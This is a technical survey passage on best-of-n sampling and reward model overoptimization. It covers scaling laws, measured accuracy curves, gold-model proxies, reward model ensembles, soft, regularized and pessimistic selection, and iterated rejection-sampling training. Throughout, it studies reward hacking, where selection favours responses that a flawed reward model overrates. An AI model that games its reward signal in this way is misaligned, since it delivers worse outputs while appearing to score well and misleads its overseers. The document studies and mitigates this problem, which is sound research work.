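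### Later tests of the law

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduces Gao's results with small public language models and a gold model trained on human preferences. Overoptimization was hard to see at the values of n that were feasible to run, so the experimenters corrupted 25% of the training labels to make it visible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends Gao's reinforcement-learning law to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. There, the law fit win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

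Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and measured best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The gain at the best n rose linearly with √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, and the square root was statistically preferable only for the larger proxies. With either fit, each doubling of the data adds little. From 600 comparisons to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

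Their theory also suggests how the largest useful n should grow with the data. In their idealized model, more selection stops helping once the KL divergence reaches a level between ln √M and ln M, ignoring constants. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to ln n − 1, the largest useful n grows at a rate between √M and M. A developer with ten times as many comparisons could then use an n about 3 to 10 times as large. The theory assumes that quality is normally distributed, but the gold scores were only approximately normal. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined in detail, the scores had a longer tail on the low side.

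Gao's law allows at most one peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that would explain this limit, which is that true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows, but the theorem is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the best-of-n curve can't turn more often than average quality does as the score rises, which allows several turns. For example, suppose a response is right if its score is between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 9% at n = 1, 71% at n = 25, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. So a single-peaked curve may fit all the available data and still be inaccurate at larger n.

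### Where measured curves rise, flatten or fall

Two early OpenAI studies found different effects from best-of-n sampling. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, best-of-4 sampling considerably increased how often people preferred its answers, and best-of-64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who created the GSM8K problems, trained a "verifier" to pick correct solutions. Accuracy improved up to about n = 400 and then declined, which they attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

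The table compares these with later measurements. All of them use automatic correctness checks except WebGPT, Gao's gold model and the personal writing tasks.

| Task | Reward model | Largest n | Shape | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-based question answering | WebGPT's | 64 | Gain at 4; 64 beat reinforcement learning | OpenAI |
| GSM8K | 6B verifier | 3,200 | Peak near 400, then falls | Cobbe and colleagues |
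| General instructions, gold model | 3M to 3B proxies | 60,000 | Rises, then falls | Gao and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Reward model without added caution | 512 | Peak at 79.3%, falls to 71.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| GSM8K | One reward model, three language models | 512 | Rises, then falls | Schweisthal and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Four open reward models | 256 | No clear fall | Gui and colleagues |
| MATH-500 | Skywork Qwen3-4B | 256 | Rises throughout | Gui and colleagues |
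| MATH-500 | Tulu-3 8B | 256 | Flat from about 64 | Gui and colleagues |
| Mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following | 13 reward models | 32 | No clear fall | Gui and colleagues |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | Eurus-RM-7B | 32 | Peak at 2, then falls 5.9 points | Gui and colleagues |
| MBPP+ | Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B, Nemotron-340B | 32 | Falls from the start, by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points | Gui and colleagues |
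| Mathematics and code | Skywork Qwen3 8B | 8,192 | Still rising | Yano and colleagues |
| Personal headlines and titles | General reward model | 30 | Flat, or below random choice | Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization* |
| Five personal writing tasks | One reward model per user | 30 | Rises throughout | Zhang and He |

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all four clear failures were on short programming problems. In three of these, selecting with the reward model was worse than picking a program at random from n = 2 onward. One of the three reward models has 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the problem. Most of the 13 reward models had no such problem with code, and they found that the risk depended on the pairing of language model and reward model.

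On mathematics, best-of-n performance with recent reward models mostly improves or levels off as n grows into the hundreds, and in one case into the thousands. The exception is GSM8K, where three curves fall, though another set of curves does not. The studies used different reward models and language models, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

Low validity was a good warning sign in these data that a curve would turn, although in principle validity doesn't determine whether it will. Gui and colleagues tested how well two measurements on one half of the data predicted where a smaller n would clearly help on the other half. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy among the top eighth of responses scored 0.98 and ordinary pairwise accuracy scored 0.97. A smaller n clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases, so the comparison can't settle which measurement is better.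 But a developer whose reward model has low within-prompt validity also has reason to suspect an early peak. This fits Gao's finding that larger proxies, which predict the gold labels better, also have curves that bend less.

### A reward model with almost no validity

Zhang and He studied writing tasks in which the best response depends on the user, such as composing a headline in a particular journalist's style. A language model wrote 30 candidates for each request, using examples of the user's earlier work. Zhang and He measured quality by word overlap with what the user had written. A reward model trained on all users' data together chose no better than chance among titles for scholarly papers. On news headlines, its choices were close to random or worse for n up to 30. A perfect selector would have steadily improved quality in both tasks as n grew.

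This is what selection theory predicts for a reward model with no validity. On the titles, the general reward model's scores correlated negatively with quality for 46% of requests. Zhang and He call these cases "reward hacking", but that may be too strong. A correlation measured on 30 candidates has a standard error of about 0.19, so even if the true correlation were zero for every request, about half of the measured correlations would be negative. The 46% figure is what one would expect if the reward model were uninformative on nearly every request, rather than actively misleading on almost half.

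The same reward model's average correlation of 0.24 per user may still be consistent with random choices, because it pools all of a user's requests and so can reflect which requests are easy.

Training a separate reward model for each user didn't solve the problem by itself. On product reviews, a quarter of these models gave nearly constant scores, and selecting with them did worse than selecting with the general model. The version that worked also learned how uncertain each prediction was, so unpredictable examples had less influence during training. It improved steadily with n on all five tasks, and at n = 30 it achieved 51% to 84% of the gain from perfect selection.

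Zhang and He used the measured correlations to predict each curve, with a formula that is essentially ρσ√(ln n) adjusted for users and requests on which the reward model fails. The effective correlation was 0.20 for the general model and 0.61 for the best one. Under the normal model, an effective correlation of 0.61 should capture 61% of the gain from a perfect reward model, which is within the measured range. Their predictions were off by 4.4% on average for the general model and 1.7% for the best one. These are percentages of the whole quality score, not of the gain, so a flat line might come almost as close for a reward model that barely improves anything. The agreement is encouraging for the normal model at n = 30, but it is not evidence about n = 1,000.

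### Can a gold model stand in for people?

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want. One of their examples shows this second gap. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy selected "A sponge" at n = 10, which solves the riddle, and an answer about potholes at n = 30,000. The gold model scored the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55, so by its scores the larger n produced the better answer.

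If everything is normally distributed and the proxy gets information about human preferences only through the gold model's labels, the proxy's validity for human judgment is its validity for the gold score multiplied by the gold model's own validity for human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a gold model for short stories that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs. The usual conversion gives a validity of 0.79, so about a fifth of any gain measured by the gold model would disappear under human judgment. The true loss could be smaller, because readers' votes are noisy, or larger, because the test pairs were selected partly for clear differences in votes.

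The correction also assumes that the gold model is as reliable on selected responses as on ordinary ones. Raychev and colleagues caution that their 79% figure comes from stories written by people and may not apply to the output of an optimized model. A gold model is also a reward model, with its own quirks at the top of its scale. If the proxy shares those quirks, the gold score can keep rising even when human judges would see a decline. The proxy probably does share them, because it learns from the gold model's labels and often comes from a similar family of models.

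Conclusions can depend on the choice of gold model. Raychev and colleagues trained language models using two kinds of judges, those that reason before answering and those that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, training with the immediate judges led to higher peak quality according to the same gold model. A smaller follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. These experiments changed the language model through training, so they are only indirect evidence about best-of-n sampling, but best-of-n results could depend on the gold model in the same way.

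Two other features of gold experiments distort the peak, in opposite directions. Gao's gold model labelled every pair without random error, whereas human annotators often disagree, and their noisier labels give a weaker proxy that is likely to peak earlier. Many of Gao's proxies were also tiny by current standards, and a modern reward model may peak much later or not at all.

Gold experiments are therefore good evidence for comparisons, such as whether a larger reward model or more training data allows a larger n, but poor evidence for the particular n at which people would notice a decline. Tasks with checkable answers are better for locating the decline, although the GSM8K results show that the answer for one reward model may not hold for another. For open-ended writing, very few curves are based on human judgment, and WebGPT's stops at n = 64.

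## Making stronger selection safer

A developer whose results get worse at large n can make the reward model's scores more accurate, or rely less on small differences between the highest scores. Many employers do the first by giving applicants several tests, and some do the second by treating applicants with close scores as equals.

### Averaging several reward models

Suppose k reward models each have validity ρ, and the scores of any two correlate at r among responses to the same prompt. If the developer puts the scores on a common scale and averages them, the average has a validity of

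ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

To derive this, let true quality and every score have a standard deviation of 1. Each score has a covariance of ρ with quality, so their sum has a covariance of kρ with quality. The sum's variance is k + k(k − 1)r, where the first term comes from the individual scores and the second from the pairs. Dividing kρ by the square root of that variance gives the formula, which also holds for the average.

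The table shows the validity of the average when each reward model has a validity of 0.4.

| Reward models | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Averaging reward models can multiply validity by at most 1/√r, no matter how many the developer adds. That limits the gain to 41% when r is 0.5 and 5% when r is 0.9. To find out whether an ensemble could be worth building, the developer can measure r without human labels by scoring a few hundred responses with every reward model.

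With r = 0.5, four reward models choosing among 8 responses gain as much as one choosing among about 17. At n = 64, four match one at about n = 400. The ensemble therefore reaches the same gain without selecting as far into the top of the score range, where the relation between score and quality is least certain. With r = 0.9, four reward models choosing among 8 responses gain only as much as one choosing among about 9.

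The formula assumes that the reward models are equally good. If r is 0.5, averaging a reward model of validity 0.5 with one of validity 0.2 gives a validity of 0.40, which is worse than using the better one alone.

### Do reward models share their errors?

Two reward models can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. If each has validity ρ and their errors correlate at q, their scores correlate at r = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)q. With a validity of 0.4 and unrelated errors, r would be only 0.16, and averaging four such models would raise the validity to 0.66. At the same validity, an r of 0.5 means that the errors correlate at 0.40, and an r of 0.9 means that they correlate at 0.88.

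In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors in nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent information.

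Those correlations are between right-or-wrong errors, and correlations between the underlying scores would usually be higher. Combining four reward models that each have a validity of 0.4 would raise the validity to 0.51 if their errors correlated at 0.4 within prompts, and to 0.46 if they correlated at 0.6.

Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as a majority vote on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and better on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). But the best judge varied by dataset, and a user can't identify it in advance without labelled data.

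Other studies also find that a group of judges is worth fewer independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones on RewardBench, and 3.4 and 2.9 on two other sets of comparisons. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimate that four reward models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true number could be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share.

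One cause, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), is that developers often train all members of an ensemble from the same base model, which can leave them with the same flawed preferences. An earlier study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which Afrin and Shihab summarize, found that ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training, but that all the members still missed some of the same flaws.

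Averaging reward models can make a shared flaw slightly more dangerous because it narrows the spread of ordinary scores. With a single reward model, a flaw that doesn't change quality makes average quality fall as the score rises only if it adds more than 2 standard deviations to the score. By the same calculation, for an average of four reward models with r = 0.5, the threshold is 1.6 if the flaw affects all four and 6.3 if it affects only one.

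Scores alone can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if you add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract it from every reward model's error, all the scores stay the same. Disagreement between reward models measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the models' internal activity and counts contradictions that several models share, which gives a minimum for their shared error without labels. This count misses shared mistakes that are consistent with each other.

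### Ensembles in best-of-n experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining five reward models:

- the average score
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a multiple of the variance among the five

The experimenters trained all five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. With 44-million-parameter reward models and n up to 12,500, all three rules ended with gold scores about 30% higher than those of single reward models. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, the advantage was about 75%. Averaging still led to overoptimization in that case, while the other two rules showed no decline in gold score.

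This result is better than the evidence on shared errors would suggest for five near-copies. The use of a gold model may partly explain it, since any quirks the five reward models shared with the gold model counted as quality.

Afrin and Shihab found a smaller benefit on problems with checkable answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K test problems, and five reward models scored them. Selecting the answer with the highest average score was right on 10.0% of the problems. Using the best single reward model, chosen on separate data, was right on 7.5%, and four more elaborate ways of combining scores were right on 9.2% to 10.8%. These differences amount to at most four problems. In a more precise comparison over all possible panels, five reward models beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model solved only about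 3% of problems per attempt, so the benefit may be different for a stronger one.

### Multiple hurdles

An employer can also require applicants to pass a separate cutoff on each test. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives an example with two tests that have validities of 0.40 and 0.35 and correlate at 0.30. If each cutoff is at the median and half of all applicants would succeed, 30% pass both tests and 70.5% of those succeed. If the employer instead averaged the two scores and hired the top 30%, 72.2% of those hired would succeed. Averaging does better under the normal model because a very good score on one test can make up for a slightly weak score on the other.

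The same compensation is a weakness when one score is badly wrong. A response that gets an absurdly high score from one of four reward models could still have the highest average, but it would fail the cutoffs of the other three if they gave it mediocre scores. Choosing the response with the highest minimum score works similarly, because it is equivalent to raising a common cutoff on all the reward models until one response is left. For two reward models with validity 0.4 and r = 0.5, the lower score correlates at 0.44 with quality, compared with 0.46 for the average, so this protection sacrifices little accuracy when neither score is badly wrong.

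Fixed cutoffs can reject every response. With a 30% pass rate, all 8 responses would fail for about 6% of prompts. The service then has to lower a cutoff, draw more responses or return nothing.

Hurdles can also save money, because an expensive judge has to score only the responses that pass a cheap check. All Hands AI's coding agent, for example, ran ordinary software tests before its critic model. The judge then scores a narrower pool of responses, so the developer should measure its validity among those that pass the check.

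### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n sampling replaces the choice of the top scorer with a weighted lottery. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, use this version:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Convert each score to the share of the model's responses to that prompt that score lower, so that scores run from 0 to 1.
3. Give each response a weight of exp(t × score), where t sets how strongly the lottery favours high scores.
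4. Pick one response at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

If t is 0, every response is equally likely to be selected. If t is very large, the top scorer is nearly always selected, as in ordinary best-of-n. Suppose four responses have converted scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20. With t = 8, the first is selected 59% of the time, the second 39%, and the other two less than 2% together. With t = 64, the first is selected 96% of the time.

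For a fixed t, drawing more responses eventually stops making selection stricter. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, proves that the distribution of selected responses approaches a fixed limit as n grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In that limit, with t = 8, the selected response is on average at the 87.5th percentile of scores, the same as with ordinary best-of-7. For larger t, the limit is about as selective as ordinary best-of-(t − 1).

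The next table applies this to two of the earlier hypothetical reward models, both with a validity of 0.4. Average quality rises in a straight line with the score for one model and bends down at high scores for the other. Gains are in units of σ.

| Rule | Straight | Bending |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-8 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary best-of-256 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| Soft best-of-256, t = 8 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

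The lottery prevents most of the loss with the bending reward model but gives up half of the gain with the straight one. Ordinary best-of-8 does the same with 1/32 as many responses. Soft selection is more useful when the developer uses the original scores instead of percentiles. The lottery then gives responses nearly equal chances on prompts where the scores are close together, and nearly always picks the top response when its score is far ahead.

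Aminian and colleagues tested the percentile version on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A 1-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 256 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the selected ones for harmlessness. Under ordinary best-of-n sampling, harmlessness rose with n when the reward model was strong but fell at large n when it was weak. Soft selection reduced the fall. The weak reward model had little effect overall, though, with average harmlessness staying between 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a range of 0.50 to 0.85 for the strong one.

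Their theory also favours ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is perfect, because their upper limit on the quality lost is then always lower than for the soft version. They also tried Huang and colleagues' more cautious selection rule, which performed about as well as the soft version but was harder to tune.

### Regularized best-of-n

Regularized best-of-n sampling keeps the choice of a single winner but subtracts a penalty from each score:

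adjusted score = score − w × penalty

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The method comes from *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024). Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compared three penalties:

- **Improbability:** the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model would write the response.
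- **Distance:** how much the response differs in meaning, on average, from all n candidates. A separate model represents each text as a list of numbers, and the penalty compares these lists.
- **Shortness:** 1 divided by the number of tokens in the response.

With a very large w, the distance penalty outweighs the reward model's score, and the method picks the most typical response. Yu and colleagues object that this penalty takes a lot of computation as n grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of n. With the distance measure Ichihara and colleagues used, however, a program can compare each response with the average of all the lists, so the computation grows only in proportion to n.

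Ichihara and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model. They used five reward models to select responses and a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, to define true quality. They tuned w on 1,000 prompts and tested it on others. The table shows how often each rule beat ordinary best-of-128 on the harmlessness prompts, counting ties as half a win.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with Eurus | Random response | Most typical response | Distance penalty | Shortness penalty |
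|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 40.8% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 49.9% | 51.6% |

The distance penalty clearly helped only when the reward model was almost useless. With SHP-Large, a random response beat the selected one slightly more often than not. With the best reward model, the tuned penalty did no harm, but the most typical response won only 14.8% of the time, so a badly chosen w could sharply lower the win rate. On general instructions, the distance penalty won between 49.0% and 50.7% of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

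The improbability penalty did badly, winning as few as 13.9% of comparisons. Its tuned weight was always 0.0001, the smallest value the researchers tried. Since a weight of zero would have reproduced ordinary best-of-n and scored 50%, the weights they tried were probably too large.

Regularization also has a theoretical justification. Ichihara and colleagues show that randomized versions of the first two rules maximize quality in the worst case over a set of possible reward errors. They did not check whether real errors fall within that set. Their experiment compared the rules only at n = 128, so a smaller n might have brought the same improvement with the weak reward models.

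### Pessimistic selection

Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each response's reward score based on how unusual the response is. To measure this, they sample ordinary responses from the language model, record the activity these produce in the reward model's early layers, and train a second network to predict that activity from the text. The second network predicts well on text like its training data and worse on other text, so the size of its error indicates how unusual a response is.

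The selection rule puts the reward scores and the prediction errors on the same scale and combines them, with weight w on the prediction-error penalty. At w = 0 only the reward model counts, and at w = 1 only familiarity does. Training the second network requires prompts but no quality labels.

They trained it on GSM8K problems and used it on three benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter language model. MATH-500 contains harder math problems than GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

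| Benchmark | Reward model only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the reward model alone at its best n, so lowering n would not have achieved the same gain. The rule was also fairly easy to tune. At n = 512, accuracy was 80.2% with a weight of 0.6 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, compared with 71.2% without the penalty in the same test. The prediction target mattered more than the weight. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

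On the two harder benchmarks, selecting by familiarity alone beat both rules that used the reward model. This resembles the success of choosing the most typical response with SHP-Large, and it suggests that the reward model was a poor guide on those problems.

Some of the improvement probably comes from selecting answers in the right format. The prompt required the final answer to follow a special marker. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top-ranked response among 1,000 was wrong and lacked the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th to first. They also note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, but some don't follow the required format. Filtering out badly formatted responses first might have achieved part of the same gain, but the experiment didn't test this.

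The theory behind the pessimistic rule assumes that true quality depends only on familiar features of a response and that all of the reward model's errors come from unfamiliar ones. If everything is also normally distributed, the usual gain formula applies and ordinary best-of-n keeps improving with n. The pessimistic rule does better because it removes the source of the errors, which raises validity. The theory explains why the penalty could help, but it doesn't predict the decline seen on GSM8K.

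The assumption fails when the best responses are unusual, and the penalty then makes them less likely to be selected. An original proof or an unexpected joke may look just as unfamiliar as a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The experiments used problems with known answers and mainly one fairly weak reward model, so they provide little evidence of how much the penalty would lower response quality with a good reward model on open-ended tasks.

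### Banding in hiring

Employers who use banding treat close scores as equal and choose among the tied applicants on other grounds, such as experience or the diversity of the workforce. The width of a band usually depends on how reliable the test scores are. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.90, the difference between two people's scores has a standard error of 10 × √(2 × 0.10) = 4.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a band of 8.8 points. If the top applicant scores 85, everyone above 76 counts as equal.

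Wayne Cascio and colleagues proposed bands that move down the list as the firm hires the top scorers. Frank Schmidt objected in 1991 that banding is inconsistent. It treats an applicant 8 points below the top scorer as equal to the top scorer, but not an applicant 9 points below, although the test can't reliably tell these two applicants apart either. Schmidt also argued that a difference too small to be statistically significant is still useful, because higher scorers perform better on average.

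Schmidt's second objection is particularly strong for best-of-n sampling, where only the average result matters. If a reward model has a validity of 0.4 and a service picks at random among the top 4 of 64 responses instead of taking the top scorer, the gain falls from 0.94σ to 0.76σ, about what ordinary best-of-22 would achieve. If the band included every response whose quality wasn't significantly different from the top scorer's, it would be more than 6 standard deviations wide. That would usually include all 64 responses, so the service would be picking at random from the whole set.

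The usual formula for the band's width doesn't suit reward models either. Most give the same response exactly the same score every time, so their reliability is 1 and the band has zero width, even if their validity is low. The formula makes more sense for LLM judges whose grades vary from one attempt to the next.

Soft best-of-n avoids a band's sharp cutoff, since a small difference in score only slightly changes the chance of being selected, but it has the same drawback as any random choice. A better use of a band is to decide which responses to check again, as when Landesberg regraded the two leading candidates only if their scores were close. A service could also return the shortest response in the band, if users value brevity and the scores are nearly equal.

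### What each method needs

| Method | Extra models | Quality labels | Extra computation | Setting to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average or lowest score | k − 1 reward models | None to combine scores | k scores per response | None |
| Average minus variance | k − 1 reward models | To tune the penalty | k scores per response | Penalty weight |
| Multiple hurdles | At least one more scorer or check | To set the cutoffs | Small if the cheap check comes first | One cutoff per hurdle |
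| Soft best-of-n | None | To tune t | Almost none | t |
| Regularized, distance penalty | A model that represents meaning | To tune the penalty | One short pass per response | Penalty weight |
| Regularized, shortness penalty | None | To tune the penalty | Almost none | Penalty weight |
| Pessimistic selection | A trained predictor, and access to the reward model's internal activity | To tune the penalty | About one more score per response | Penalty weight |
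| Banding with a second look | A second scorer, or repeated grading | To set the width | Only for close scores | Band width |
| Smaller n | None | To choose n | Less than before | n |

If the correlation r between two available reward models is well below 0.9 and their validities are similar, averaging their scores is the safest first step, since it has no setting to get wrong and helps even when a single reward model would be good enough. A developer who can identify a specific flaw, such as a missing answer marker, can use a hurdle to reject responses that have it, which takes less compute than averaging.

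Every other method in the table needs quality labels to tune its setting, and those labels must include responses with very high scores. The same labels would show which n works best for ordinary best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm can use them to set either n or the strength of a soft rule. A penalty or lottery is worth its extra complexity only if it beats ordinary best-of-n at its best n. Of the experiments on softer selection, the one on pessimistic selection makes this comparison most clearly.

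## Selecting training data by reward score

Best-of-n sampling requires generating n responses every time someone uses the model. A developer can instead generate the responses once, in advance, and train the model on the highest-scoring ones. If the training works perfectly, a single response from the new model is as good on average as the best-of-n choice from the old one. But the new model also learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly, and any later selection with the same reward model helps less.

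### Generate, score, keep, train

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, set out the usual loop for this kind of rejection sampling:

1. Take a batch of prompts and draw K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the responses kept.
4. Repeat with the new model until the average score stops rising.

The acceptance ratio, 1/K, is another name for the selection ratio. Meta used a similar loop for *Llama 2* (2023), generating the answers at each stage with the most recent model. Only the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers, and Meta trained the smaller versions on its highest-scoring answers.

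### One winner per prompt, or the top of a pool

A developer can also pool the responses to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring fraction. This is closer to hiring, but it requires scores that are comparable between prompts.

Suppose a reward model gives three responses to prompt A scores of 5, 4 and 1, and three responses to prompt B scores of 3, 2 and 0. Keeping the best response to each prompt selects the 5 and the 3. Keeping the top third of the pool selects the 5 and the 4, both from prompt A. Adding 4 to every score for prompt B makes them 7, 6 and 4. The best response to each prompt stays the same, but the top third of the pool is now two responses to prompt B. As noted earlier, both sets of scores give the same Bradley-Terry training loss.

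Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well reward models select from a pool of responses. Their main data came from HelpSteer, in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored four responses to each of 378 prompts, and the researchers kept the top-scoring 30%, or 454 responses. The selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would average 2.83 and selecting by the human ratings themselves would average 3.73, so the reward models achieved 41% to 56% of the largest possible gain over random selection.

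The researchers then removed the differences in average score between prompts by generating twelve extra responses to each prompt and subtracting their average score from each candidate's score. This centering can't change the order of responses to the same prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the average rating for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was about three quarters of that reward model's advantage over random selection.

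So the level of the scores was useful, even though pairwise training does not determine it. The two reward models that lost most from centering had been trained only on pairs. The level was useful partly because the prompts differed, and differences between prompts accounted for about 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings. However, the level is not reliable enough for a fixed cutoff. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% on a related dataset.

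Responses with a higher average rating aren't necessarily better training data. Part of the advantage of uncentered scores comes from taking more responses to prompts the models already answer well. Centering moved 28 to 91 of the 454 places to the third of prompts with the worst-rated candidates, where a language model may have more to learn. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained language models on preference data filtered with and without centering. Both won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained model, so the test couldn't show which data was better.

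### The better ranker can select worse data

A separate training experiment shows that a reward model that ranks responses to one prompt well doesn't necessarily select well from a pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses. One version learned the differences within each group and the group's average rating. A second learned only the differences, and a third learned the differences and averages that the researchers had shuffled between prompts.

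At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned only differences had the highest accuracy on pairs from the same prompt, at 76.1%, compared with 75.3% for the version with correct averages. But the responses it selected from the pool were rated 0.12 points lower on average. The pattern was the same at 0.6 billion parameters, and at both sizes its selections had a lower average rating in all five training runs.

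For best-of-n sampling, or for training on one winner per prompt, the version with 76.1% accuracy is still the natural choice.

### Three rounds with the same reward model

Selecting winners narrows the spread of reward scores, and a model trained on those winners produces outputs with the narrower spread. This is direct range restriction, so Thorndike's formula for it gives the reward model's validity in the next round.

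In the earlier example, answers average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the reward model has a validity of 0.4, and n = 8. If training reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, the first round raises the average to 65.7 points. Scores then have 61% of their original spread and the validity falls to 0.26, as in the earlier example of feedback on best-of-8 winners. The standard deviation of quality falls only to 9.5 points, because most of the variation in quality is unrelated to the score.

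The second round's gain can be calculated without the formula. *BOND* (2024) points out that best-of-n sampling from a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² sampling from the original model. Two rounds of best-of-8 therefore equal one round of best-of-64, and three rounds equal one of best-of-512. The last column of the table uses the "bending" reward model described earlier, which also starts with a validity of 0.4 but gives its highest scores to worse responses.

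| Round | Equivalent n | Spread of scores before the round | Validity before the round | Gain in the round | Average quality after | Average quality after, bending reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 0.40 | 5.7 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| 2 | 64 | 61% | 0.26 | 3.7 | 69.4 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 512 | 45% | 0.19 | 2.8 | 72.2 | 59.6 |

The validities in the table are for the straight-line reward model, with which repeated rounds need only 24 responses per prompt to give the same result as 512 in a single round. With the bending reward model, repeated rounds can do harm. The developer never uses an n above 8, which is close to the best value for a single round, but by the third round the model being trained is worse than it was before any training. A limit on n protects against overoptimization only if it applies to the product of the n values from all rounds. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann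 Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves a similar accumulation for a softer method that weights responses by their scores instead of keeping only the winner.

The same arithmetic applies to a user of the finished model. If the developer trained on best-of-8 winners and the user then runs best-of-8 with the same reward model, the user gains 3.7 points rather than 5.7. With a different reward model that has a validity of 0.4 on the new model's responses, the user would gain about 5.4 points.

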